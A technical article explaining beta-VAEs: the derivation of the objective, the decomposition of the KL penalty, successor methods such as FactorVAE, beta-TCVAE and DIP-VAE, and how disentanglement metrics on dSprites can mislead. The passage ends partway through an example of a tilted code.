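# Beta-VAE: disentangled latent codes from a KL penalty, and why the penalty cannot target chosen factors

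## Autoencoders, latent codes and what disentanglement means

A beta-VAE is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example in a dataset into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the example from that list. It differs from the variational autoencoder (VAE), on which it is based, only in how heavily training weights one penalty. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2016 and 2017. They found that, without any labels, it often learns to use single numbers in the list to track single properties of an image, such as an object's vertical position or its size. Such a list is called disentangled.

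An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an input x to a code z, a vector much shorter than x, and the decoder reconstructs x from z alone. Training adjusts both together to bring the reconstruction close to x. The coordinates of the code, z_1, z_2 and so on, are called latents.

dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, is an example. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) ran the first experiments on these images in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, and Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published them for general use in *dSprites*. The dataset has 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one white square, ellipse or heart. The shape has one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and every combination occurs exactly once, with no noise (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280).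 Each image has 4,096 pixels, but about 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats, are enough to identify it among all the others. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) used a code of ten latents for these images in *β-VAE*.

A generative factor is a property that varies across the data and helps produce each example. In the dSprites dataset, the factors are shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Matthey and colleagues built the dataset as a "unit test", a programmer's term for a small check with a known right answer. The factor values that produced each image are known, unlike those behind a photograph, so anyone can compare them with what a network has stored in its latents.

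### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder encodes each input as a single point. If it is trained only to reconstruct its inputs, the encoder may arrange those points in any way that lets the decoder tell them apart, so the arrangement need not mean anything. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the point with a distribution. For each input, their encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each latent. These define the posterior q(z|x), a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so for any one input the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others.

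To obtain an actual code, the network draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and computes, latent by latent,

z = μ + σ × ε

This formula makes training practical. Gradient descent requires calculating how a slight change in μ or σ alters the result, which cannot be done directly through a random draw. With the randomness supplied separately as ε, z becomes a smooth function of μ and σ.

The model also needs a prior p(z), a fixed distribution towards which training pushes the codes. The usual choice is a standard Gaussian, in which each latent independently has mean 0 and variance 1. To generate an image, the model draws z from the prior and passes it to the decoder, which outputs the probability that each pixel is white. A good model assigns high probability p(x) to the real images. However, p(x) is an average over every possible code, which can't be computed exactly when the decoder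 is a neural network. Training therefore maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a more tractable quantity that never exceeds log p(x).

The derivation takes a few lines, here in the version that Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, prefer. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over codes drawn from q(z|x) leaves it unchanged. Bayes' rule then allows p(x) to be rewritten as p(x,z) / p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the prior and the decoder jointly imply for this image. Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the logarithm splits the expression in two:

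log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

E_q stands for the average over codes from q(z|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. Leave out the KL term and the remainder cannot be larger than log p(x), hence "lower bound". The size of the gap shows how poorly the encoder's posterior approximates the true one. Since p(x,z) = p(x|z) p(z), the bound also has a more useful form:

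ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E_q[log p(x|z)], is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over codes sampled from the image's posterior. For a binary image, this log-probability is a sum over pixels. If the decoder gives a white pixel a probability of 0.9 of being white, that pixel contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the probability is 0.5, the pixel contributes about −0.69.

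The KL term measures how far the posterior for this image lies from the prior. For Gaussians it has an exact formula:

KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

A latent that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image is passive. It adds nothing to this sum and gives the decoder no information. A latent that places an image at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 is informative and adds 2.3 nats. The two terms of the ELBO therefore conflict. Well-separated means and small standard deviations make reconstruction sharper, but the KL term is smallest when all images share one broad posterior. A plain VAE weights both terms equally, while a beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number beta, usually greater than 1. In the 2016 experiments on the shapes, with beta at 4, five of the ten latents carried information after training and the other five matched the prior.

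### What counts as disentangled

Higgins and colleagues take their definition of disentanglement from *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012). A code is disentangled when each latent responds to changes in one generative factor and hardly at all to changes in the others. A common way to look for this is a latent traversal, a row of decoded images made by changing one latent while keeping the rest fixed. With a disentangled code for dSprites, one such row shows a heart moving from left to right at constant height, size and angle.

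*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the factor, and describes the key intuition as a change in one factor leading to a change in one latent. A code can meet the definition of Higgins and colleagues but fail this one. Suppose it stores the angle of rotation as a cosine in one latent and a sine in another. Each latent depends on rotation alone, as Higgins and colleagues require, but turning the shape changes two latents. The beta-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on the shapes used two latents for rotation, and they appeared to encode its cosine and sine. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) calls the first requirement modularity (each latent captures at most one factor) and the second compactness (each factor is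 captured by a single latent).

Neither version fixes the order of the latents. If latent 3 encodes scale and latent 7 encodes height, swapping them leaves the code just as disentangled, and so does flipping the sign of either one or rescaling it. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, accept these changes as harmless, which they are for anyone who can inspect the latents afterwards. But disentanglement alone is not enough for someone who needs latent 3 in particular to encode scale.

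Disentanglement has no universally accepted formal definition. Some papers include statistical independence in the definition. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) does so explicitly, and a survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Disentangled Representation Learning*, interprets the standard definition as including it. For beta-VAEs, this usage obscures the fact that a code can have independent latents and still mix its factors.

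### Independence, reconstruction and mere presence

Take only the two positions in dSprites, horizontal (u) and vertical (v), and rescale each so that its values follow a standard Gaussian across the dataset. (With 32 values apiece the fit is approximate.) Now let the code be

z_1 = (u + v) / √2 and z_2 = (u − v) / √2

If u and v are independent standard Gaussians, then so are z_1 and z_2. The latents match the prior exactly, and knowing one gives no information about the other. But moving the shape to the right changes both latents, and varying z_1 alone moves the shape along a diagonal. Higgins and colleagues likewise note that principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions in data, and independent component analysis, which finds independent ones, do not in general find directions that line up with the generative factors.

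Independence here is a property of the aggregated posterior q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A diagonal covariance in each image's posterior does not guarantee it, because the noise around each code can be uncorrelated while the posterior means lie along a slanted line.

A disentangled code can also have dependent latents. Suppose we remove from dSprites every image with a small shape in the left half of the frame, and a code stores horizontal position in z_1 and scale in z_2. Traversals are as clean as before, but the latents are now dependent because any shape in the left half must be larger. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit. If one latent encodes the shape of a banana, the colour is most likely yellow, so even a perfect shape latent carries information about colour. Their test instead requires that a latent give no further information about the other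 factors once the value of its own factor is known.

Independence can also fail to pick out any one set of factors. Simon and colleagues ask whether to describe a ball's position on a field by two Cartesian coordinates or by distance and angle. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent and the polar ones are not, so a preference for independence favours the Cartesian pair. But if the positions form a round, bell-shaped cloud about the centre spot, and distance is measured from that spot, the coordinates within each pair are independent. A code with one latent for distance and one for angle is then disentangled with respect to the polar factors but entangled with respect to the Cartesian ones. Whether a code is disentangled therefore depends on which factors one has in mind, and the data do not always determine which to choose.

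Good reconstruction doesn't show that a code is disentangled either. In the diagonal code above, the decoder can recover the horizontal position exactly, as (z_1 + z_2) / √2, and the vertical position as (z_1 − z_2) / √2, so it can draw the same images as a decoder that receives u and v directly. Higgins and colleagues report that entangled codes often gave the sharpest reconstructions, while well-disentangled codes often gave blurry ones because a restricted code loses fine detail. With the right architecture and beta, they could often get both disentanglement and good reconstruction. In their 2016 preprint, they suggested that people may have overlooked the ability of VAEs to disentangle because they usually selected models by reconstruction quality.

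Finally, a code may contain all the information about a factor without isolating it in any one latent. For example, if the six scales s are numbered from 0 to 5 and the 32 horizontal positions p from 0 to 31, a single latent can store both as 32s + p. Each of the 192 combinations has its own value, so no information is lost. But as the latent increases, the shape moves right until it reaches the edge, then jumps back to the left and grows. Raw pixels are the extreme case, since together they contain every factor in dSprites but no pixel isolates one. Almudévar and Ortega use "explicitness" for the property of containing all the information about a factor, and regard it as desirable in any representation, disentangled or not. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict a factor from a code. A linear probe would predict the horizontal position from the diagonal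 code without error, which would show that the code contains the position but not that a single latent holds it.

### Why separate latents were wanted

Bengio and colleagues based their argument for disentangling on how images are formed. Light sources, shapes and materials interact, objects cast shadows on one another, and the pixels record only the result. It is often hard to know in advance which factors will be relevant to a task, and the same features may have to serve several tasks. They therefore concluded that the most robust approach was to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical, rather than build features that ignore whatever is irrelevant to one task.

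A disentangled code is meant to let people who want to understand a model read its latents one at a time, and let people who want to edit its output control each property separately. Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) demonstrated such control in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* by changing only the lighting latent in a face's code and decoding the face again. Researchers still pursue this goal with newer models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, describes sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's entangled internal activity as features that researchers can analyse independently, and which they now apply to large language models.

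Kulkarni and colleagues obtained a latent for lighting by sorting the training images into small batches in which only one known variable changed, such as the direction of the light or the angle of the head, and pairing each variable with a latent chosen beforehand. Most earlier methods also needed some information about the factors. Higgins and colleagues list ten works from 2011 to 2016 that required the number of factors, their nature, or both. They judged that purely unsupervised methods had not scaled well until shortly before their own work. Locatello and colleagues mention other kinds of prior knowledge used in older work, including how a factor changes the image and how samples are related, as with the frames of a video.

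Beta-VAE replaced the labels and sorted batches with a single adjustable number, the weight on the KL penalty. Does a heavier penalty isolate generative factors in single latents? If it does, can a user choose before training which factors those will be and which latents will hold them?

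## The beta-VAE objective and the parts of its KL penalty

Higgins and colleagues derived the loss of the beta-VAE from a limit on the code. They looked for the best reconstruction that a model can achieve while the KL divergence between its posterior and the prior stays below some number ε:

maximise E_q[log p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) < ε

The standard tool for such a problem is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a charge on whatever the limit restricts:

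F = E_q[log p(x|z)] − β (KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − ε)

The multiplier β is zero or positive. For a given β, the product βε is a constant with no influence on training, and without it the objective becomes

L = E_q[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1, this objective is the ELBO. β and ε describe the same restriction in two ways. An appendix to the paper explains that β is the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction term improves as the limit ε increases. If the solution for some limit has β = 4, raising that limit by 0.1 nats improves the reconstruction term by about 0.4 nats. In practice, the user picks β, and training determines how many nats the code carries. Higgins and colleagues could not calculate the best β in advance because it depends on the best ε, which varies with the dataset and the architecture. They searched for it, either with a score that needs some labelled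 factors or by looking at latent traversals.

The derivation yields the form of the loss, but it doesn't require beta to exceed 1 (a loose limit gives a smaller multiplier, and a limit that never binds gives zero) or show that a tight limit separates factors. The paper offers only a conjecture that disentangling needs a beta above 1 and that higher values encourage it. The reasoning is that a code with little capacity has to be efficient, at least some of the factors behind the images are independent, and the KL term encourages independence between latents in q(z|x). An efficient code for such data should then give the independent factors their own latents, though factors that depend on one another may stay entangled in the remaining latents.

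The last step in that reasoning is weak as stated, because the diagonal covariance matrix already makes the latents in q(z|x) independent, whatever the value of beta. The independence that could matter is between the latents in the aggregated posterior q(z), which appears in the objective only when one averages the KL term over the images and splits the average into parts.

### What one latent costs

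For a single image, each latent adds ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to the KL divergence, by the closed form from the previous section. Take a latent with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2. The mean contributes ½ × 2.25, or 1.13 nats. The standard deviation contributes ½ × (0.04 + 3.22 − 1), also 1.13 nats, so the latent contributes about 2.25 nats in all, compared with zero for a passive latent.

The KL penalty grows with the square of μ but only logarithmically as σ shrinks. Doubling μ to 3 adds 3.4 nats, while halving σ to 0.1 adds only about 0.7. The encoder can therefore store more detail with a smaller increase in the penalty by reducing the noise and keeping the means within the range of the prior.

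With β = 4, the KL penalty on the same latent is 9 nats instead of 2.25, so using the latent raises the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 9 nats. In a black-and-white image, raising the probability of a pixel's true colour from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 nats. An ordinary VAE offsets the penalty by improving about four pixels by that much, whereas this beta-VAE must improve about fifteen. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) points out that a high enough β pulls every posterior mean towards 0 and every variance towards 1, until the posterior hardly depends on the image.

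The reconstruction term is a sum over pixels, so a given β is a stricter penalty on a small image than on a large one. To account for this, Higgins and colleagues also report a normalised value, βM/N, for M latents and N input values. On the simple shapes, they used β = 4 with 10 latents and 4,096 pixels, which gives a normalised value of about 0.01. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they used β = 250 with 32 latents and 12,288 colour values, which gives about 0.65. The two settings differ by a factor of more than 60 with or without normalising, so a β that works on one dataset is a poor guide to another.

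### Information, dependence and mismatch

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average KL term into three parts. For one image and one code, the KL term averages the quantity log[q(z|x) / p(z)]. Multiply and divide inside the logarithm by the aggregated posterior q(z), and again by the product of its marginals, Π_j q(z_j), which is the distribution the codes would have if each latent kept its own spread of values but the latents were independent. The logarithm then separates into a sum:

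log[q(z|x) / p(z)] = log[q(z|x) / q(z)] + log[q(z) / Π_j q(z_j)] + log[Π_j q(z_j) / p(z)]

Averaging over all images and their codes turns each piece into a quantity that is never negative. Since the prior is itself a product over latents, the last piece breaks up into one term per latent:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between the input and the code, the average amount of information, in nats, that a sampled code gives about which image produced it. It ranges from zero, when all posteriors are identical, to log N for a dataset of N different images, when no two posteriors overlap and each code therefore identifies its image. For dSprites, the maximum is 13.5 nats.

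The middle term is the total correlation, a measure of dependence among the latents across the dataset. For two latents it equals their mutual information, which is −½ log(1 − ρ²) if they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.8 that is −½ log 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. Either latent then allows a fair guess at the other, so the two store some of the same information.

The remaining term measures how far each latent's distribution over the whole dataset is from the prior. A latent whose codes form a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 contributes 0.81 nats. Halving the encoder's means and standard deviations for that latent reduces its contribution to zero, and reconstruction is unchanged if the decoder doubles the latent again.

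For example, suppose a code has two latents, both with σ = 0.2 for every image. Over the dataset, each latent follows a standard Gaussian, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The average KL is then log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, per latent, and 3.22 nats in total. Each latent matches its prior, so that part of the penalty is zero. The total correlation is 0.51 nats, and the remaining 2.71 nats are information about the images. With β = 4, the penalty rises to 12.88 nats, of which about 2 come from the dependence between the latents and nearly 11 from the information about the images. Beta multiplies all three parts equally, including the information that the decoder needs.

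Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, had earlier measured a coarser version of this split, with dependence and mismatch combined in the single term KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). They trained ordinary VAEs on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, which limits the information to log 60,000, or 11.0 nats. With ten latents, the average KL was 19.17 nats, of which 10.82 were information and 8.35 were divergence between q(z) and the prior. With two latents, the information was 7.20 nats and the divergence only 0.21. The information in the ten-latent model was close to its limit, which means the posteriors of different images barely overlapped. Raising beta in that model would at first put more than half of the added penalty on the information.

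Hoffman and Johnson also observe that q(z) can in principle approach the prior without any loss of modelling power. With good enough networks and optimisers, the dependence and the mismatch would therefore vanish even with β = 1. The information would remain, because reconstruction depends on it, and a higher β would affect only that term. The 8.35 nats show that real networks fall well short of this. Kumar and colleagues give the same shortfall as their reason for penalising the aggregated posterior directly, since training on the ELBO may reduce its divergence from the prior but still leave a large gap.

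Researchers have disagreed about which of the three parts accounts for the success of the beta-VAE. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the total correlation. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, reason similarly that a heavier penalty on KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) helps disentangling by making the latents more independent, while a heavier penalty on information mainly damages reconstruction. They cite InfoGAN, a model from 2016 that disentangles by *raising* the information that an image carries about some of its latents. But they don't recommend removing the penalty on information, and they mention a related autoencoder without it whose designers found it crucial to add noise to the encoder's input. Some restriction on information may therefore be needed, even if a beta well above 1 restricts it more than necessary.

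### Beta as a change of prior

The same split leads to another interpretation of beta, in which the weight on the KL term stays at 1 and the prior changes. Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017), in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior*, argue that training with a modified beta amounts to approximately fitting an ordinary VAE whose prior depends on the codes themselves. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders*, give the formula for this implicit prior:

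r(z) ∝ q(z)^(1−β) p(z)^β

Substituting r(z) into the KL divergence of q(z) from r(z) gives β times the divergence of q(z) from p(z), plus the logarithm of the constant that makes r(z) integrate to 1. A weight of 1 on the divergence from r(z) therefore acts like a weight of β on the divergence from p(z), but the match is incomplete. The beta-VAE objective omits the normalising constant, and it also multiplies the penalty on information by β, which no choice of prior can reproduce.

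With β = ½, r(z) is proportional to the square root of q(z)p(z), so the prior moves part of the way from p(z) towards q(z), the distribution of the encoder's codes. Hoffman and colleagues analysed models with β below 1. They estimated the normalising constant of r(z) and found that these models can give held-out data a higher likelihood than standard VAEs do.

When β is above 1, where researchers look for disentanglement, the implicit prior moves away from the codes. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian, β = 4, and the codes in one latent follow a Gaussian with variance 0.8, slightly narrower than the prior. The formula then gives an implicit prior with variance 4, which pushes the codes outwards much harder than the standard Gaussian would. If the variance of the codes falls to 0.75 or below, the implicit prior r(z) no longer has a finite integral, so it is not a probability distribution.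 For a large β, the implicit prior is therefore a useful way to picture the extra pressure on q(z), but it is not always a distribution one could sample from.

Mathieu and colleagues prove a different identity, which holds for each image separately and doesn't involve q(z). The beta-VAE objective equals, up to a constant, an ordinary ELBO with the prior p(z)^β (rescaled to integrate to 1) plus (β − 1) times the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how spread out it is. When p(z) is a standard Gaussian, p(z)^β is a Gaussian with variance 1/β. Setting β = 4 is the same as shrinking the prior to a standard deviation of 0.5 and adding three times the posterior's entropy to the objective. The shrinkage changes little, because the networks can rescale every latent to compensate, so the main effect is to reward noisier codes.

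On this account, beta chiefly controls how much the posteriors of different images overlap. The entropy of a Gaussian posterior does not depend on its mean, so the entropy bonus does not directly push the encoder to arrange the means along any particular axes. Mathieu and colleagues still consider the right amount of overlap necessary for a meaningful code. With too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which nearby codes may belong to dissimilar images, and with too much, it carries no information.

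This explanation emphasises information, whereas Chen and colleagues emphasise dependence between the latent variables. Their results are consistent with both. They compared total correlation with disentanglement at different values of beta, averaging over 40 random initialisations. The two had a strong negative relationship in models trained with a separate penalty on total correlation, but a weaker relationship in beta-VAEs. Reducing dependence therefore seems to explain only part of the effect of a higher beta in a beta-VAE.

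### Penalising dependence without penalising information

If dependence is the part worth penalising, the obvious remedy is to keep the ELBO unchanged and add a penalty on dependence alone. Three methods from 2017 and 2018 do this. They differ mainly in how they estimate the dependence, which is difficult because q(z) is an average over the posteriors of every image in the dataset. For dSprites, evaluating q(z) exactly at a single code would require computing 737,280 densities, and training requires the value at every step.

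**FactorVAE.** Kim and Mnih subtract a multiple of the total correlation from the ordinary objective:

ELBO − γ KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j))

They avoid computing either distribution by sampling from both. To sample from q(z), they pick images at random and draw a code for each. To sample from the product of the marginals, they take a batch of these codes and shuffle each latent's values separately across the images, which removes any dependence between latents without changing the distribution of each one. They then train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If it assigns a code probability D of being real, log[D / (1 − D)] estimates log[q(z) / Π_j q(z_j)], and the average of this quantity over real codes estimates the total correlation. They train the autoencoder and the discriminator at the same time.

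The estimate was consistently too low in Kim and Mnih's tests, but training with it still reduced the true total correlation, and a larger γ reduced it further. They had first tried to approximate q(z) from the codes in a single batch. Even with batches of 10,000 images, this gave negative estimates of the total correlation, which cannot be negative.

On dSprites, the best FactorVAE setting (γ = 40) averaged about 0.82 over ten random seeds on the disentanglement score introduced in the FactorVAE paper, where 1 is perfect. The best beta-VAE setting (β = 4) averaged about 0.73 with about the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes, the two methods' best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5 per cent lower. The best-scoring FactorVAE on dSprites had a worse estimated log-likelihood per image (−51.9) than the best-scoring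 beta-VAE (−46.1), and both were worse than an ordinary VAE (−43.3). On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE's log-likelihood was better than the beta-VAE's.

In **beta-TCVAE**, Chen and colleagues give each of the three parts its own weight. After trying other combinations, they left the weights on information and mismatch at 1 and applied beta only to the total correlation. The ordinary ELBO already counts the total correlation once, so this is the same objective as FactorVAE with γ = β − 1. For the two correlated latents in the earlier example, a beta of 4 gives a penalty of 4.75 nats instead of 12.88, because the 2.71 nats of information keep a weight of 1.

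Their estimator needs no discriminator. A code usually has a high density under the posterior of its own image and almost none under the others, so a random batch that happens to omit that image badly underestimates q(z). Chen and colleagues always include the code's own image. For a batch of M images from a dataset of N, they estimate log q(z) as

log[ (1/(NM)) Σ_j q(z|x_j) ]

where the sum runs over the batch. The estimate is still biased downwards, but it adds no network and no further setting to tune.

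Chen and colleagues compared methods by the mutual information gap (MIG), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the information about each factor is concentrated in one latent. On dSprites and on synthetic 3D faces, beta-TCVAE had the highest median score. Raising beta also did less damage than in a beta-VAE, where the penalty on information eventually made the latents less useful. On images of chairs, beta-TCVAE captured the material and the leg rotation of swivel chairs, both of which the beta-VAE had missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a code needs more information to include such subtle properties. Removing the penalty on information completely made no significant difference, which supports their view that the weight on total correlation is the one that matters, at least when the penalty on information is already no higher than in an ordinary VAE.

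The gains varied between runs that differed only in random initialisation. About half of the beta-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, while some of the rest scored poorly. Architecture also mattered. With fully connected layers on dSprites, FactorVAE did worse than the beta-VAE, the reverse of what Kim and Mnih found with convolutional layers. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) chose beta-TCVAE as their base model but still considered unsupervised methods too variable for real-world datasets.

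**DIP-VAE.** Kumar and colleagues replace the total correlation with something much easier to calculate, the covariance matrix C of the codes. If q(z) matched a standard Gaussian prior, every variance in the matrix would be 1 and every covariance 0. DIP-VAE, short for "disentangled inferred prior", penalises departures from those values:

ELBO − λ_od Σ_{i≠j} C_ij² − λ_d Σ_i (C_ii − 1)²

Here λ_od weights the penalty on covariance between latents, and λ_d weights the penalty on variances other than 1. Kumar and colleagues estimate C directly from each batch, without a discriminator. The method detects only linear dependence. If one latent is large whenever another is far from zero in either direction, their covariance can be zero even though they are dependent. For dSprites, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third-order moments to one version of the method, to detect some of the dependence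 that covariance misses.

The two versions use different covariances. DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the posterior means, so it requires every latent's mean to vary, even when there are more latents than factors. A single factor may then spread over several latents. DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the sampled codes, which includes their noise. A latent with nothing to encode can therefore reach a variance of 1 through noise alone and stay passive. This suits a model with ten latents trained on dSprites, which has five factors.

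The results of Kumar and colleagues only partly support their claim that their method avoids the conflict between disentanglement and reconstruction. They used a score called SAP, which measures how much better the most predictive latent for a factor predicts it than the second most predictive one does.

| Model on dSprites | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
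| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ_od = 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-II nearly matches the SAP score of the best beta-VAE with 30 per cent less reconstruction error, but its error is still more than four times that of the ordinary VAE. DIP-VAE-I keeps the error low but loses most of the gain in SAP. It does better on CelebA, where it almost matches the SAP score of a beta-VAE with β = 32 and its reconstruction error is close to that of an ordinary VAE. Kim and Mnih wanted to include DIP-VAE in their comparison but could not reproduce it, because the paper gave too little detail and there was no public code.

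All three methods are based on the assumption that the latent variables should be independent. When the factors are correlated in the data, penalizing dependence discourages a code that represents them faithfully. Chen and colleagues tested this on faces that varied only in pose, with some combinations of horizontal and vertical angle up to four times as common as others. Beta-TCVAE could still learn a disentangled code and did better than the beta-VAE, but it was less likely to succeed than when poses were sampled evenly.

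A low total correlation does not guarantee a disentangled code, even when the factors are independent. Kim and Mnih note that it is zero when every latent is passive and the code carries no information. It is also zero for some informative codes that mix the factors, such as the diagonal code of the previous section, which stores the sum and difference of two positions. If both latents have equal noise, the diagonal code matches a code with one latent per position in information, total correlation and fit to the prior. The beta-VAE and its three successors then penalise the two codes equally, so any preference for separate positions has to come from differences in the noise.

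## How disentanglement is scored, and the results in favour of beta-VAE

The value of the objective does not show whether a beta-VAE has isolated its factors, so researchers have to examine the trained model. Latent traversals are the easiest check, but Kim and Mnih consider them too subjective and too slow for comparing methods, since a fair comparison would mean inspecting them for many images, random seeds and stages of training. Higgins and colleagues devised a numerical score for their 2017 paper.

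### Naming the fixed factor

If two images show shapes of the same size and differ in everything else, a disentangled model's codes for them should agree in the latent for scale and differ in the others. Higgins and colleagues turned this expectation into a test:

1. Pick one factor at random, for example scale.
2. Generate two images with the same scale and random values of every other factor. Encode both, using the posterior means as codes, and take the absolute difference between the codes, latent by latent.
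3. Repeat the second step for L pairs and average the differences. This gives one vector, with an entry for each latent, which carries the label "scale".
4. Make many such vectors for all the factors, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. Its accuracy on new vectors is the score.

Suppose each factor has its own latent, and each latent follows a standard Gaussian over the dataset. With scale fixed, the scale latent's entry in the averaged difference vector is 0. The other entries are about 1.13, the average distance between two random draws from a standard Gaussian, so the classifier only has to find the zero. Averaging over pairs is needed because the two images in a single pair may also happen to have almost the same horizontal position. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do any complicated untangling itself.

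They applied the test to dSprites with a beta-VAE (β = 4) and several alternatives. Two alternatives used the first ten components from principal component analysis (PCA) and from independent component analysis (ICA). Another was the Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network (DC-IGN) of Kulkarni and colleagues, the semi-supervised model that learns from sorted batches.

| Code | Score on dSprites |
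|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| PCA | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA | 42.03% |

The beta-VAE and the ordinary VAE had the same architecture, so the difference of almost 38 points between their scores is good evidence that a higher beta makes the code more disentangled. The traversals also showed more disentanglement in the beta-VAE, which had one latent for each position coordinate, one for scale and two for rotation. In the ordinary VAE, all but one of the latents encoded at least two factors.

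The score of 99.23 per cent, however, makes the beta-VAE look better than it is. The classifier chose among only four factors: the two positions, scale and rotation. Shape, for which the beta-VAE had no separate latent, was not included. Guessing would score 25 per cent and an untrained network scores 44, so the useful range is narrower than 0 to 100. Higgins and colleagues also trained ten copies of each model and ran the classifier three times on each copy. They discarded the lower half of each model's thirty scores to remove a few runs that had diverged, so the table describes only the better half of the results.

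Another reason to interpret the scores cautiously is that PCA gets 84.9 per cent, 23 points more than the ordinary VAE, even though principal components do not generally line up with the factors.

In a second test, they trained linear classifiers to predict the value of each factor from the whole code. The beta-VAE's accuracy averaged 43.04 per cent over all five factors, slightly above PCA's 41.25. The ordinary VAE averaged 21.77, close to the 20.39 of an untrained one. PCA did better than the beta-VAE on both position factors, and ICA did better on shape. Like any linear probe, these classifiers show only that a higher beta made the factors easier to recover from the code.

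The good results also depended on the choice of beta and on the dataset. For a given architecture, the score rose with beta up to a point and then fell, and codes with more latents needed a higher beta. The dataset also had to sample its factors finely. When Higgins and colleagues thinned out dSprites so that neighbouring positions, sizes and angles were further apart, the score dropped. Having fewer images doesn't fully explain the drop, because the same model still disentangled a subset of about 55 per cent of the data in which the steps stayed small.

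### What a perfect score can hide

Kim and Mnih found that a model can score 100 per cent on this metric without encoding one of the factors. Their example is a beta-VAE trained on dSprites that used only three latents, for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and did not encode rotation. When one of the three encoded factors is fixed, the corresponding entry in the averaged vector is close to zero. When rotation is fixed, no entry is close to zero, and the classifier learns to predict rotation from that pattern. With K factors, a model therefore needs to disentangle only K − 1 of them to get a perfect score. Kim and Mnih also found that the score rose the longer they trained the classifier, so two laboratories could give the same model different scores.

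Their replacement, usually called the FactorVAE metric, also starts by fixing one factor. They encode 100 images that vary in everything else, divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset so that a latent with a narrow range gains no advantage, and record which latent varies least. After 800 such batches, they assign each latent to the factor for which it most often varied least. The score is the share of batches in which this assignment gives the right factor, and there is no classifier to tune. A factor now counts only if some latent stays still when that factor is fixed, so the model without a rotation latent would score about 75 per cent on the same four factors.

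Kim and Mnih's best beta-VAE setting averaged about 0.73 on this metric, far below the 99.23 per cent in the original paper. The metric is only part of the reason, since they also used a different architecture and averaged over all ten random seeds. But the best models in their experiments still had trouble with rotation, which the original metric can miss, and with shape, which Higgins and colleagues left out.

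Both metrics can also overlook mixing. Take the horizontal position u and the vertical position v, rescaled as before to follow standard Gaussians, and tilt the code by 30 degrees:

z_1 = 0.87u + 0.5v and z_2 = −0.5u + 0.87v

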